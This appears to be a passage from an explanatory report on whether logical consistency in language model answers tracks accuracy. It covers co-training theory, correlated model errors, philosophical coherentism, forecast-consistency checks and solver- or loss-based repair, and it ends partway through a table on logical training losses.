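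Even with independent views, agreement alone would not be enough to identify the correct labelling. Blum and Mitchell note that four ways of labelling the examples would make the two classifiers agree perfectly: the correct labelling, its reverse, "yes" to everything and "no" to everything. The initial classifier's slight advantage over chance distinguishes the correct one from the others. They add that the theorem's strength makes its independence assumption look less plausible.

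Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 web pages from four university computer science departments. The task was to recognise course home pages, which made up 22% of the collection, starting from 12 labelled examples. Co-training cut the error rate of the word-based classifier from 12.9% to 6.2%. The link-based classifier's error rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, and the error rate of the two combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. These results are averages over five random splits of one dataset. Blum and Mitchell did not establish what caused the gains, so the experiment shows that co-training can help but does not test the independence assumption.

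The theorem shows how to learn from agreement but not how accurate a particular pair of classifiers is. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) gives an upper bound on error that can be computed from unlabelled data. The bound relies on the views being independent given the label. Any connection between the views must then come through the label, so two classifiers that agree often must have learned a lot about it.

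For a large sample, their bound is roughly the disagreement rate divided by the difference between the agreement and disagreement rates. Suppose that for each label the first classifier gives, the second agrees 90% of the time and disagrees 10% of the time. The second classifier's error rate is then at most about 0.1/(0.9 − 0.1), or 12.5%. Requiring this agreement for every label rules out classifiers that always give the same answer. The bound relies on independence, because a lack of contradictions alone does not limit the error rate.

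The bound does not determine which label is which, since the classifiers might have swapped "yes" and "no", but a few labelled examples can settle that. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is "at best only approximately true in practice", and later theory has relaxed it. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) uses a condition called expansion, which requires, roughly, that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh the mistakes. Blum and Mitchell's independent views are a special case of this condition, so strict independence is not necessary.

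### Language models often share errors

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the case for treating models from different companies as independent sources. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. The average was 60% on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger one, compared with 33% and 13% if models picked among the wrong options at random.

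Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more similar errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But agreement on a tempting wrong option is still misleading, because the models share the same error.

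Kim and colleagues also measured what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for others, so that agreement with this judge is used to estimate accuracy. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially those from the judge's own company, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low because their correct answers counted as wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

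*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in newer models tested on legal knowledge. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. Training a model to match its own majority answer has the same problem, since repeated samples from one model have even more in common.

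### Whether coherence makes truth more likely

Philosophers have a similar dispute about coherence. Beliefs in a coherent set are logically compatible and also support one another. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) gives the example of three unreliable witnesses to a robbery. One says that John was at the scene, another that he has a gun, and the third that he transferred a large sum to his bank account soon afterwards. None of these claims implies another, but each makes the others more likely.

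The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement between such witnesses can make their story highly probable if they speak independently. There are many possible false stories, so witnesses who are wrong will rarely tell the same one. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a case with ten suspects, including Smith, who starts with a 10% probability of guilt. Each witness names the culprit 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine suspects at random. The probability that Smith is guilty rises to 40% after one witness names him, 80% after two and 96% after three. The reasoning fails if the wrong witnesses tend to name the same innocent person, as the models in the Colombian test tended to choose the same wrong option.

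Lewis held that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independence was enough. Olsson, generalising a proof by Michael Huemer, showed that Lewis was right under the usual definition of independence. A witness who names suspects at random is as likely to name Smith if he is innocent as if he is guilty, so Smith's probability of guilt stays at 10% however many such witnesses name him. Similarly, in the agreement formula, a source at chance agrees with any independent source exactly half the time, however accurate the other source is.

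Roche defends BonJour by interpreting a report that lacks credibility as one that leaves the claim with a probability of 50%, not one that leaves the probability unchanged. In the case of the ten suspects, a report that raises Smith's probability of guilt from 10% to 50% would lack credibility in this sense, even though it is strong evidence. Two independent reports of this kind would raise the probability to 90%. Roche's reading makes BonJour's claim consistent with the mathematics, but the claim no longer shows that agreement can create support when the individual reports provide none.

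Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that greater coherence can make a set of beliefs less likely to be true. In their example, a detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding this belief makes the set more coherent, but the belief could also be false, so the probability that every belief in the set is true falls.

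The standard reply is that this argument compares the wrong probabilities. The detective has learned something new, and the comparison should include the evidence for each belief. Luc Bovens and Olsson constructed a case in which the larger, more coherent set is also more probable once the calculation includes the witnesses' reports of its claims.

This reply does not show that coherence generally leads to truth. One way to measure the coherence of two claims is to divide the probability that both are true by the probability that at least one is. This gives 1 if the claims are equivalent and 0 if they cannot both be true. Olsson applies the same measure to larger groups of claims. Suppose two people report that a die landed on one. In another case, 99 people report a one and the hundredth reports "one or two". The two reports are more coherent on this measure, but the hundred are more convincing.

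Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence avoids such problems, and Olsson proved a similar result in 2005. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, which Olsson wrote, sets out what the proofs assume:

- The reports are independent given the facts.
- Each report has some credibility of its own.
- Any two sets under comparison come from equally reliable witnesses.
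- Coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, not on who reports them.

Even under these favourable conditions, a more coherent set can be less likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses two sets of three claims, and which set is more probable depends on how reliable the witnesses are. The table gives a similar example. Before any reports, each story has a 10% chance of being entirely true. Story A has a 10% chance of containing exactly one false claim and an 80% chance of being entirely false. Story B has a 90% chance of containing exactly two false claims.

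| How much more often a witness makes a claim when it is true than when it is false | Probability that story A is entirely true | Probability that story B is entirely true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40% | 31% |
| 20 times | 95% | 98% |

Story A is more probable than story B when the witnesses are weak, but less probable when they are strong. A coherence measure that ignores the witnesses' reliability ranks the stories the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who report the same claim. Olsson varies the claim's prior probability and then chooses a reliability that reverses the ranking.

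Some defenders of coherence reject the assumptions. Huemer, who now considers his earlier proof against BonJour mistaken, argues that the usual formula does not capture what people mean by witnesses being independent. He also doubts that coherence depends only on the content of the claims. Others want the comparison to hold more factors fixed. Olsson replies that Huemer's changes depart from the standard use of probability, and that holding enough factors fixed would make coherence lead to truth by definition. Ted Poston argues that the result against BonJour comes from the probabilistic framework and need not apply to theories that define coherence through explanation.

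Other defenders accept the proofs but argue that they establish only that every measure has exceptions, not that exceptions are common. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one. William Roche has shown that learning that a set is coherent raises the probability of each of its members, although the rise may be small. These results support coherence as a fallible sign of truth. How good a sign it is for a particular model depends on how often that model's errors agree, and a tester can find that out only by checking some of its answers against the facts.

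## Probability forecasts: consistency tracks accuracy, but repairing it may not raise accuracy

Repairing contradictory yes-or-no answers can make them less accurate. Probabilities allow smaller adjustments, and for any inconsistent set there is a consistent one with a lower total error whatever the outcome. In tests on language models, however, repairing inconsistent probabilities has not reliably made forecasts more accurate.

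### The guaranteed improvement

The usual measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to P and 0.6 to not-P. If P is true, the forecasts score 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, for a total of 0.52. If P is false, the scores swap and the total is the same. Moving both forecasts to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, whether or not P is true.

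Statisticians call consistent probabilities "coherent". Bruno de Finetti proved the general result for squared error, and James Joyce extended it in 1998 to other measures of error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for every continuous scoring rule that is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. They also proved a converse, that if a forecast is consistent, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible case. Later versions of the theorem, which *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses, do not require the total score to be a simple sum of separate scores.

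Whether the repair improves the score depends on the scoring rule. The absolute difference between probability and outcome is not a proper score. Under that rule, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total error of 1.0, as do forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5, so changing the first pair to the second does not reduce the error.

The proof for squared error is geometric. The two forecasts are the coordinates of a point, with the probability of P on one axis and the probability of not-P on the other. The possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the consistent forecasts form the straight line between them. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual outcome. The shortest path from (0.6, 0.6) to the line meets it at a right angle at (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving the forecast there reduces its squared distance to either outcome by the squared length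 of that path, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

With more complicated rules, moving to the nearest consistent forecast lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.95 to E and 0.55 to F, although E cannot happen without F. The nearest consistent forecast is 0.75 for both, a squared distance of 0.08. The total squared error falls by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only F happens.

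The guarantee covers only the total score. In the first example, if P is true, the Brier score for P alone rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The forecast for not-P improves by slightly more, but that does not help someone who asked only about P. The guaranteed gain is also small when the inconsistency is small, at only 0.005 for two probabilities that add up to 1.1. And a consistent forecast can be very bad. Giving 0.1 to P and 0.9 to not-P scores 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 if P is true, more than three times the score of the inconsistent pair in the first example.

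*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an election example. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent forecast is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, the repair improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the repair makes it worse, but the sum of the squared errors in the two probabilities still falls from 0.04 to 0.025, as the theorem requires.

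### Measuring inconsistency as guaranteed profit

Paleka and colleagues used the guaranteed improvement to measure inconsistency. They imagine a trader who bets against a forecaster's probabilities. If the probabilities are inconsistent, the trader can choose bets that make money whatever happens. The measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. Moving the probability of an event from p to q earns the trader log q − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it does not. The guaranteed profit therefore equals the guaranteed improvement in the forecaster's total score under a logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper.

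If a forecaster gives probability a to a statement and b to its negation, the measure is

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

When a and b add up to 1, the two square roots are a and 1 − a, so V is zero. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a V of about 0.01, the level at which a set of forecasts fails the check, and forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 give about 0.04. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, even though their sum is off by 0.1, the same as for 0.5 and 0.6. A second, "frequentist" measure compares the violation with the random error of a hypothetical forecaster who estimates probabilities by sampling.

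The study covered fifteen forecasters built from eight language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some forecasters reasoned step by step before giving a probability. One set of questions had 242 from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other had 1,000 that a language model had generated from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

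GPT-4o wrote the logically related questions, and an automatic check rejected those without the required relation. Each forecaster answered every question separately. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average violation with its average Brier score, leaving out forecasters that scored worse than always forecasting 50%. The table gives the ten rules and the correlations for the profit measure. A positive correlation means forecasters with larger violations tended to make larger errors.

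| Check | Rule for the probabilities | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P are equal | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is at most Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "P and Q" is at most the smaller of P and Q, and at least P + Q − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least the larger of P and Q, and at most P + Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
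| And-or | P + Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | P times "Q given P" times "R given P and Q" equals "P, Q and R" | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q", weighted by the probabilities of Q and not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 |
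| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was a good guide to accuracy on both question sets. Forecasters with larger negation violations tended to be more accurate on the news questions but less accurate on the other set. With ten checks and at most fifteen forecasters, chance probably inflated the highest correlation. But chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because the conditional check had a correlation of at least 0.69 on both question sets and with both measures of inconsistency.

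Paleka and colleagues caution that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The forecasters' Brier scores also correlated with the underlying models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency score was therefore only a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy than a general knowledge test.

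Some of the rules are also easy to satisfy without any information about the questions. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten checks, including negation (since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1), paraphrase and expected evidence. It would fail the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5, as well as the two-step conditional and "but" checks. The three checks it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions.

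### Repairing a forecast with related questions

The correlation raises the question of whether making a forecaster more consistent would also make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a procedure called ArbitrageForecaster, which they applied to GPT-4o mini. It works as follows:

1. Take the question to be forecast and generate related questions that fit one of the rules.
2. Ask the model for a probability on each question separately.
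3. Find the consistent probabilities that would give the trader the largest guaranteed profit.
4. Return the new probability for the original question and discard the rest.

For the negation rule, step 3 combines two forecasts for P: the direct one, and the 1 − b implied by a forecast of b for not-P. The procedure converts both to odds, multiplies them, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. With forecasts of 0.8 for P and 0.6 for not-P, the implied forecast for P is 0.4. The odds are then 4 and 0.67, the square root of their product is 1.63, and the new probability is 0.62.

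The output can still be inconsistent, because each question gets its own set of related questions. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The procedure returns about 0.55 for the first question and 0.65 for the second. Repeating the procedure on its own output reduces the gap, but the number of calls to the language model grows quickly. With all ten rules, one round takes 49 calls per question, and four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question. The experiments therefore used only a few of the rules. The table shows the results on the news questions after four rounds.

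| Rule used for the repair | Failure rate on that rule, before and after | Average violation over all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43%, 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27%, 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43%, 6% (negation); 27%, 2% (paraphrase) | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27%, 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair reduced violations of the rule it used. But negation repair made violations of other rules more common, with failures on the "and" check rising from 20% to 65%, and the forecasts became less accurate. Brier scores improved somewhat after paraphrase and expected-evidence repair. Paleka and colleagues describe these runs as preliminary and conclude that the procedure did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules.

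These results are compatible with the theorem because the theorem covers the total score across all the related questions, while the experiment scored only the original one. In the example with 0.8 and 0.6, suppose P turns out to be true. The repair improves the total Brier score from 0.40 to 0.29 but worsens the score for P alone from 0.04 to 0.14, because it uses the model's poor answer to the negated question to adjust its good answer to the original.

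The procedure guarantees a better total logarithmic score, but the total Brier score can still get worse. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to P and 0.5 to not-P, and P turns out to be false. The procedure changes the forecasts to about 0.91 and 0.09. The total logarithmic penalty falls from 5.3 to 4.8, but the total Brier score worsens from 1.23 to 1.65.

Whether repair improves the original forecast depends on what the related answers add. Averaging in the answer to a reworded question can reduce some random variation. The answer to a negated question may add mostly errors if the model handles negation badly. In the extreme case, a model that overlooked the word "not" would give both questions the same probability, and negation repair would turn every forecast into 50%. Poor handling of negation might explain why negation repair did worse than paraphrase repair, but the experiment did not test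 this.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer models satisfy simple consistency rules more often. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether models gave consistent probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes and to pairs where one outcome implies the other, such as a bitcoin price above $220,000 and one above $200,000. Most scored very well.

Harder tests still reveal differences, and more consistent models still tend to be more accurate. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They measured inconsistency as the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked at the model's stated probabilities. In one case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. A trader who staked a third of a dollar on each narrow range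 and a third against the combined range would gain about one cent whatever the return.

The average guaranteed profit varied almost a hundredfold between models, from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models still ranked very similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which could have made those models both more accurate and more consistent. Andrews and Sarkar also found that consistency depended on the prompt. Naming the company and adding a news headline made the main model they studied less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase inconsistency tenfold.

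A correlation across models does not establish that consistency causes accuracy, because training for accuracy can also produce consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained on the outcomes of its forecasts then had fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests, although the training had not targeted consistency.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compared answers from the same model, so differences in ability between models did not affect the comparison. In one type of problem, a source reports a claim, and the model must judge from the source's past record whether it is careful or careless. Potash used separate prompts to ask for the probability of the claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was careless. By the expected-evidence rule, the first answer should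 equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probabilities that the source was careful or careless. Potash generated the problems from known probabilities and could therefore measure the error of every answer.

In all seven models, answers with a larger gap between the direct forecast and the weighted average tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this relationship is automatic, because two estimates of the same quantity that lie far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The gap is still a useful warning when the right answer is unknown.

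A large gap between the direct answer and the weighted average does not show which estimate to keep. Among answers with large gaps, the weighted average was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller error on average. Replacing direct answers with weighted averages would therefore have helped Gemini and hurt the other two models. These comparisons rest on only 16 to 32 answers per model.

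### Using past accuracy and reasoning to guide repair

Statisticians face the same choice when they forecast a total and its parts separately. Suppose a retailer forecasts total sales of 100 but regional sales of 60 and 50, which add up to 110. Adjusting the forecasts so that they add up is called forecast reconciliation. The simplest method changes all three by the same amount, raising the total to 103.3 and lowering the regional forecasts to 56.7 and 46.7. As in the theorem, this reduces the sum of the squared errors whatever the actual sales are, in this case by 33.3.

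If actual regional sales are 55 and 45, the original total was right and the equal adjustment makes it wrong. Past errors can guide a better adjustment. If the squared errors of the regional forecasts have usually been 4.5 times as large as those of the total, a weighted method moves the regional forecasts 4.5 times as far, giving a total of 101 and regional forecasts of 55.5 and 45.5. The sum of the squared errors falls from 50 before adjustment to 16.7 with equal adjustment and 1.5 with weighted adjustment.

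Inconsistency can also help in deciding which forecasters to trust, because consistent people tend to forecast better. Ho (2020) found a correlation of −0.41 between coherence scores and Brier scores among 243 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, so the more consistent users tended to make smaller errors. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) found in *How generalizable is good judgment?* that "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, matched or outperformed less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on tests of coherence.

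Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, used this relationship to combine forecasts from several people. Their method, coherence weighting, gives more weight to people whose answers are more consistent. Suppose Ann gives 70% to P and 30% to not-P, while Ben gives 60% and 80%. The consistent forecast nearest to Ben's is 40% and 60%. A plain average of Ann's forecast and Ben's repaired one gives P a probability of 55%. If Ann gets three times Ben's weight because her answers were consistent, the result is 62.5%.

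*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* reports that Karvetski and colleagues found that making each person's judgments consistent improved accuracy, and that giving more weight to more consistent people improved it further. Weighting requires only that more consistent people tend to be more accurate, while repairing one person's forecasts also requires some indication of which ones to change.

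For language models, the reasoning behind each forecast may provide that indication. Yuan and colleagues tested this on a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web. For each question, another model wrote related questions, and the forecaster gave a probability and its reasons for each one. A smaller model then read all of this and revised the forecasts. Its training reward gave about equal weight to consistency, staying close to the original forecasts, and accuracy on past questions with known outcomes.

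The test used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. All 1,587 were published after the models' training data ended. The table shows changes relative to the original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements. The violations are of the rule that more general events must be at least as probable as more specific ones.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
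|---|---|---|
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Repair by an untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Repair by the trained model | −9.3% | −83% |

Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved accuracy a little. The theorem did not guarantee this improvement, because the Brier score covered only the original questions. The untrained model also removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten forecasts, which uses no consistency rule, was more accurate than either method.

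The trained model was the most accurate, though its forecasts still contained some consistency violations. Consistency alone cannot explain its gain, because the model was also trained on past outcomes. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning from the model, the improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as the improvement from moving to the nearest consistent forecasts.

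## Enforcing factual rules on a language model: solver repair and logical training losses

Making contradictory answers consistent improves accuracy only if something indicates which answer to change. Some researchers leave the language model unchanged and use a solver to revise its answers. Others build the rules into training so that the model contradicts itself less often. Both methods can raise accuracy, but consistency is not always the cause. The gain may come from true rules that people supplied or from labelled facts. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used models far smaller than today's, but they still show fairly clearly where the gains came from.

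### Repairing answers with a solver

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes a repair system built around Macaw, the question-answering model that denied that sparrows have feet. The system stores each yes-or-no answer as a belief, weighted by the model's confidence. Rules have weights too, and overturning a belief or breaking a rule incurs a penalty equal to its weight. A solver then finds the set of truth values with the lowest total penalty, a task known as weighted MaxSAT.

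Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a swallow is a bird, whether it has feathers and whether it is a fish. The rules are that no fish is a bird and that no fish has feathers, each with a weight of 1. In case A, the model's confidence is 0.9 for "bird", 0.7 for "feathers" and 0.4 for "fish". In case B, it is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, in the same order. The table gives the penalties for three of the eight possible combinations of yes and no answers. In each case, the other five have higher penalties than the lowest penalty shown.

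| What the solver could do | Penalty in case A | Penalty in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all three answers and break both rules | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reject "fish" | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reject "bird" and "feathers" | 1.6 | 0.7 |

In case A, the solver rejects "fish", and all three answers are then right. In case B, it rejects "bird" and "feathers", which leaves the swallow classified as a fish without feathers, and all three answers are wrong. In both cases the original answers were the same, the rules are true and the repaired answers are consistent, so only the model's confidence determined whether the repair helped.

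Kassner and colleagues tested their system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. Most of the statements are false, so a model could get a high percentage right by always answering "no". They therefore used F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true statements to which it answers "yes"). Macaw's recall was about 98%, but its precision was only about 54%, because it also accepted statements such as "A poodle is a bathroom."

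The solver raised F1 from 69.3% to 85.8%. Consistency, measured as one minus the conditional violation rate, rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. In one successful repair, Macaw had called pines both plants and vertebrates. The solver rejected "vertebrate" because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree.

The solver needed many related answers to identify the wrong ones, so consistency alone did not produce this gain. The questions came in ten batches, and the solver ran after each one. After the first batch, consistency was already 98.2%, but F1 was only 3 points higher than without repair. By the last batch, consistency had fallen to 96.0%, while the gain in F1 had grown to 16.5 points.

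In a separate experiment with no solver, Kassner and colleagues raised accuracy without improving consistency by putting three of the system's earlier answers about the same animal or plant before each new question. F1 rose to 77.8%, while consistency stayed at about 72%. They speculated that the earlier answers may have drawn the model's attention to relevant facts or clarified which sense of a word was meant.

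The solver also relied on a good deal of human knowledge. The implications came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and the researchers removed the false ones by hand. They set the rule weights by trying different values on 1,072 labelled facts and keeping the values that gave the highest F1.

Kassner and colleagues labelled only some of the statements in the answer key by hand and derived the other labels from the same rules. If a rule has an exception, the answer key and the repaired answers can contain the same mistake. This probably makes the gain in F1 larger than it would be against labels that people had checked one by one.

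Some repairs changed correct answers to wrong ones. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because Macaw also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. The rule set included weak reverse rules, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog or a cat or ...", to stop the solver from satisfying the other rules by marking every statement false. Together, these weak rules probably outweighed a strong rule that supported the original answer.

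In a small additional test, a person corrected the wrong beliefs, an average of six, after the first batch. Final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points beyond the direct effect of those corrections. The solver used the rules to spread a few labelled facts to other answers.

### Obtaining the rules from another model

Writing rules by hand is slow, so *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) uses a second model to find them. In its system, ConCoRD, a natural language inference model estimates whether one possible answer entails or contradicts another. A solver then weighs these relations against the first model's confidence in each answer.

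In one example, a language model's most likely answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The inference model marks the two claims as contradictory. The solver keeps "Tbilisi" for Georgia and switches to the language model's second choice for Afghanistan, "Kabul".

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the BeliefBank data with two sizes of Macaw. They also ran their solver with the hand-checked rules instead of the ones ConCoRD had inferred.

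| Model and source of the rules | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Macaw, no repair | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Smaller Macaw, inferred rules | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| Smaller Macaw, hand-checked rules | 86.2% | 93.4% |
| Larger Macaw, no repair | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Larger Macaw, inferred rules | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| Larger Macaw, hand-checked rules | 90.5% | 93.6% |

For the smaller model, the hand-checked rules produced more consistent answers than the inferred ones but a lower F1. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that ConCoRD may have scored a higher F1 because it detects and filters relations case by case instead of applying fixed rules.

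The smaller Macaw is the same size as the model in the BeliefBank experiment, but F1 before repair was 83.1% here, compared with 69.3% in that experiment. The gains in the two experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

ConCoRD needed no handwritten rules, but it did need an inference model trained on labelled sentence pairs. Mitchell and colleagues also used the 1,072 labelled facts to choose how much to trust the inference model relative to Macaw and how confident the inference model had to be before ConCoRD used the relations it predicted.

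A test with questions about photographs avoids the problem with the BeliefBank answer key because people had checked the questions. ConCoRD raised the accuracy of two models, LXMERT from 65.6% to 70.6% and ViLT from 78.4% to 80.4%. Joint accuracy, the share of question groups with every answer right, rose from 36.0% to 40.9% for LXMERT and from 48.9% to 54.8% for ViLT.

The inference model received only text, so it could not add information about the pictures. The gains came from combining the relations between answers with the confidence of the model that processed the pictures. This is fairly good evidence that enforcing consistency can itself improve accuracy, although the researchers again used labelled questions to choose the settings.

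ConCoRD chose between each model's two most likely answers. Always choosing the correct answer when it was one of the two would have raised accuracy to 82.4% for LXMERT and 88.2% for ViLT. ConCoRD achieved only 30% of that possible gain for LXMERT and 20% for ViLT.

In another experiment, Mitchell and colleagues gave ConCoRD a sentence from a document known to contain the answer and required the chosen answer to fit that sentence. This supplied fact raised the largest model's F1, here a measure of word overlap with the right answer, from 33.2% to 35.1%.

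### Turning a rule into a training loss

Solver repair has to run every time the model answers, and the model itself learns nothing from it. The alternative is to change the training loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines a loss for any logical rule:

loss = −log(probability that the rule holds)

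This probability is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations of truth values that satisfy the rule. Suppose the rule is "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal", and a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.3 to "a daffodil is mortal". The calculation treats the two answers as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities.

| Flower? | Mortal? | Probability | Does the rule hold? |
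|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | Yes |

The rule holds with probability 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.37, and the loss is −log 0.37, or about 0.99 with natural logarithms. Raising the probability of "mortal" to 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.09. Lowering the probability of "flower" to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.07, so the model can also satisfy the rule by giving its condition a low probability.

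Adding the known fact that a daffodil is a flower prevents this. Only the first row of the table then satisfies all the requirements, and the loss becomes −log(0.9 × 0.3) = −log 0.9 − log 0.3. Ordinary training would use the same loss if both statements were labelled true. So once a rule's condition is a known fact, the logical loss has the same effect as a new label for the conclusion. Any gain in accuracy comes from the rule and the known fact together, and depends on both being true.

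### Fewer contradictions at the same accuracy

In 2019, Li and colleagues trained BERT with logical losses to reduce the contradictions they had found in its judgements about pairs of sentences. Their formula differs from the one above. For the rule that contradiction is symmetric, the loss is the absolute difference between the log probabilities of "contradiction" for a pair of sentences in one order and in the other. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. Either raising the lower probability to 0.8 or lowering the higher one to 0.2 reduces the loss to zero. Another loss enforced transitivity, for example that if A entails B and B contradicts C, then A contradicts C.

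These losses need no labels, so Li and colleagues could add 100,000 unlabelled groups of sentences to the usual training data. They compared the resulting model with a BERT model given the same amount of training without the logical losses.

| Measure | Without logical losses | With logical losses |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry violations, all pairs | 19.3% | 1.1% |
| Symmetry violations, where the rule applied | 59.7% | 25.5% |
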